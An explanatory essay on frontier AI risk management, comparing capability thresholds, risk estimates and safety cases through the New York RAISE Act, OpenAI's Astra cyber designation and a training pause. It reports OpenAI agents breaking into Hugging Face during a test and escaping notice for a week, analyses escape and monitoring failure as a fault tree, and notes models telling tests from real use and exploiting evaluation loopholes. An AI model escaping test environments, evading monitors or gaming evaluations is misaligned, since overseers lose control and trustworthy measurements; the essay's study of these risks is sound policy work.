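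New York's governor signed the RAISE Act in December 2025 and amendments to it in March 2026. The amendments bring the act into line with California's law, according to *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026), a note by the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine. The amended text of the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* defines catastrophic risk as California's law does but requires companies to describe their procedures "in detail". It also requires them to report a critical safety incident within 72 hours, while California allows 15 days.

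New York can fine a large developer that breaks its own framework up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for later ones. This gives companies a reason to avoid numerical commitments, because a promise to keep the yearly chance of a catastrophe below 1 in 10,000 would be much easier to enforce than a promise of "appropriate" safeguards. The state's Department of Financial Services has broad power to make further rules, so it may eventually ask developers for more.

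The California legislature listed its reasons at the start of the law, including the dangers of hacking, biological attacks and loss of control. It cited a state working group's report but did not estimate how likely any of these dangers was. It noted that the major developers were already publishing frameworks voluntarily. The law therefore seems to have turned an existing industry practice, including the industry's preference for capability thresholds, into a legal duty. Legislators or their staff may still have read some of the quantitative work.

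### Releases after inconclusive tests

In 2025, several companies released new models with additional safeguards because pre-release tests could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices develop biological weapons (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, *International AI Safety Report*, 2026). Anthropic, for example, released Claude Opus 4 that May under stricter protections, although it had not established that the model had crossed the relevant threshold.

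"Cannot rule out" could mean a 2% chance or a 50% chance. Suppose a safeguard prevents a loss of 40 if the model has the dangerous ability and nothing otherwise. If the safeguard costs 10, it is worth installing only when the chance of the ability is above 25%, but if it costs 1, the chance need only be above 2.5%. An inconclusive test can therefore justify a safeguard that is cheap compared with the harm, without further calculation. It is a weaker basis for an expensive decision, such as holding a model back for a year.

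### OpenAI's decision on Astra

OpenAI's safety policy, the Preparedness Framework, has a "Critical" level for cyberattacks. A model reaches it if, with the right tools and access, it can find unknown security flaws and exploit them across many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* that it could not rule out that Astra, a model it had not yet released, had reached this level. OpenAI had come to this conclusion the night before, based on several days of internal tests and on expert assessments.

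On 1 September, after further tests, OpenAI concluded in *Path to Astra* (2026) that the model did meet the definition, making it the first the company had placed at that level. *OpenAI prepares Astra with restricted access to advanced cyber capabilities* (2026) reports that the evidence came from experts and from public and private benchmarks, and that Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, which tests the ability to turn software flaws into working attacks. A perfect score is good evidence that a model can do the tasks in the test, but it doesn't show how far the model's abilities extend beyond them, so the test could not distinguish Astra from a far more dangerous successor.

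OpenAI released the model two days later with stronger protections (*Safety overview*, 2026). The Critical level is defined by what a model can do, so OpenAI could apply it without estimating how many criminals would get access to the model, how often they would succeed or how much damage they would do. The reasons OpenAI gave for the designation also concerned the model's abilities.

OpenAI may still have estimated the risk from Astra without publishing the estimate. The experts may have had a model of attackers and defenders in mind, or even on paper. OpenAI has also signed the European Code, which requires companies to explain to the AI Office why they consider a model's risks acceptable before they sell it in Europe.

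An estimate of harm would have been most useful for choosing the safeguards. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reports OpenAI's warning that the safeguards might mistake legitimate work for misuse and could slow or stop tasks unrelated to cybersecurity.

Suppose users give a system ten million tasks a month, of which 100 are serious attacks. A lenient filter stops 80 of the attacks and wrongly interrupts 10,000 ordinary tasks. A strict filter stops 95 and interrupts 100,000, so it stops 15 more attacks but causes 90,000 more interruptions. If each interruption costs $50, the strict filter is worth having only if the average attack would do more than $300,000 of damage. A very rough estimate of $10 million or $10,000 per attack would be enough to choose between the filters, but knowing only that the model is at the Critical level would not.

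### The pause after the Hugging Face incident

During a test in July 2026, OpenAI's AI agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. According to Fortune (2026), OpenAI found out a week later. It then paused training of new models for two weeks while it improved its safeguards, including by monitoring its agents more closely and isolating its testing environments better. The break-in involved GPT-5.6 Sol and an unnamed model that OpenAI has since deactivated, but not Astra.

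OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published on 18 August, gives two reasons for the urgency of this work, the incident itself and the early evidence about Astra, and neither is a forecast. A company that learns about a break-in a week late can tell that its monitoring is inadequate without estimating a probability.

A fault tree could still have helped with the repairs. Serious harm of this kind requires the agents to escape the test and the staff to fail to stop them in time, so an AND gate joins the two failures. If the failures are independent, and better isolation and better monitoring each make one of them 80% less likely, the combined failure becomes 96% less likely. The improvement would be smaller if agents that were good at escaping were also good at avoiding notice.

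A model could also have provided a safety standard for restarting, which a two-week pause does not. For example, a company could resume when it estimated fewer than one undetected escape in ten years. To make that estimate, it would need to know how many comparable tests it had run, a number only the company has. One escape in 100 tests would suggest a much worse problem than one in 100,000.

The pause resembles the aftermath of Three Mile Island in that an accident exposed a weakness more persuasively than a calculation could. But the Nuclear Regulatory Commission already had a risk model it could use to look for similar weaknesses at other plants. If OpenAI has a similar model for its test environments, it would be valuable to other companies that run the same kind of test.

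### Capability thresholds and safety cases

The speed of the Astra decision is a strong argument for capability thresholds. OpenAI went from new test results to a public announcement within days, while expert studies like SaferAI's take much longer. A company that wanted such a study of every danger would have to either delay each release for months or release the model before the study was finished.

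Thresholds also let people avoid some arguments that nobody can settle. People who disagree about how many terrorists want to use AI can still agree on whether a model broke into a test network. An outside evaluator can repeat the test, and a company can decide in advance what it will do if the model passes.

Jackson and colleagues object that a capability is a source of risk, not a measure of it. The damage a capable model does also depends on who can use it and how well their targets are defended. Thresholds for cyberattacks and biological weapons do not show which danger is greater, or whether a company's safeguards are proportionate to either. In the filter example, both filters might satisfy a rule requiring "strong" protection for a Critical model.

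A safety case can fill some of these gaps. It is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. A developer might argue that the model refuses harmful requests, that monitors catch the attacks it does help with, and that staff can shut down an attacker's account in time. These arguments cover the safeguards, which a capability test does not measure.

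However, the argument has to state how its protections combine. Suppose each of the three has an independent 5% chance of failing. If any one is enough to prevent the harm, it occurs only if all three fail, a chance of about 1 in 8,000. If all three are necessary, the chance that at least one fails is 14%. A safety case written only in words could leave a reader unsure which of these applies, much like the "AND/OR?" gates in Barrett and Baum's model. Jackson and colleagues therefore want developers to use risk models as evidence within safety cases instead of choosing between the two.

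### The case for estimating the risk

The main advantage of a risk estimate is that it puts different dangers and safeguards on the same scale. A company can compare the benefit of spending another million dollars on monitoring or on vetting users, and a regulator can compare two developers. Jackson and colleagues favour such estimates, as might be expected since several of them develop risk models, but the filter example shows that the estimates are needed.

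The data may get worse, though. Estimating how much AI adds to the danger requires knowing what attackers would achieve without it, and attacks without AI will become hard to find as criminals make it part of their ordinary work. Public databases of software flaws usually do not record whether AI played a part in an attack, even when other sources confirm that it did. Participants in the workshop that Jackson and colleagues organised thought analysts might eventually have to rely on controlled trials with recruited volunteers. Capability thresholds do not have this problem, because measuring what a model can do does not require a comparison with attacks made without AI.

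Both approaches depend on tests that are becoming less reliable. Bengio and colleagues report that models now more often distinguish tests from real use and exploit loopholes in evaluations, so a dangerous ability could go unnoticed before release. A model could then wrongly appear to be below a threshold. A risk estimate can include the chance that the test was wrong, but someone has to estimate that chance. The European Code's safety margin is a simpler attempt to address the same problem.

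The *International AI Safety Report* describes risk management as increasingly common but still mostly voluntary. Twelve companies published or updated safety frameworks in 2025, and a few jurisdictions were starting to turn parts of them into law. Bengio and colleagues describe an "evidence dilemma", in which governments that act early may adopt measures that do not work, while those that wait for conclusive data may leave people unprotected. In a foreword, India's technology minister, Ashwini Vaishnaw, calls the world's risk management frameworks "still immature", with few quantitative benchmarks. This is his own judgement, not a finding of the report.

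Quantitative modellers have nevertheless gained some access to governments through the report. It draws on forecasts from the Forecasting Research Institute, and Malcolm Murray, who led SaferAI's work on risk models, was one of its chapter leads. More than 30 countries and international organisations nominated advisers to the report. It can bring estimates to officials' attention, but it recommends no policies and so does not show whether any official acted on those estimates.

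AI companies can combine capability tests with risk estimates, as reactor regulators combined fixed requirements with probabilistic models. A capability test could trigger strong protections within days, and the company could then use a slower risk estimate to decide which protections to strengthen and which to relax. The European Code already allows companies to add risk estimates to their capability tiers.
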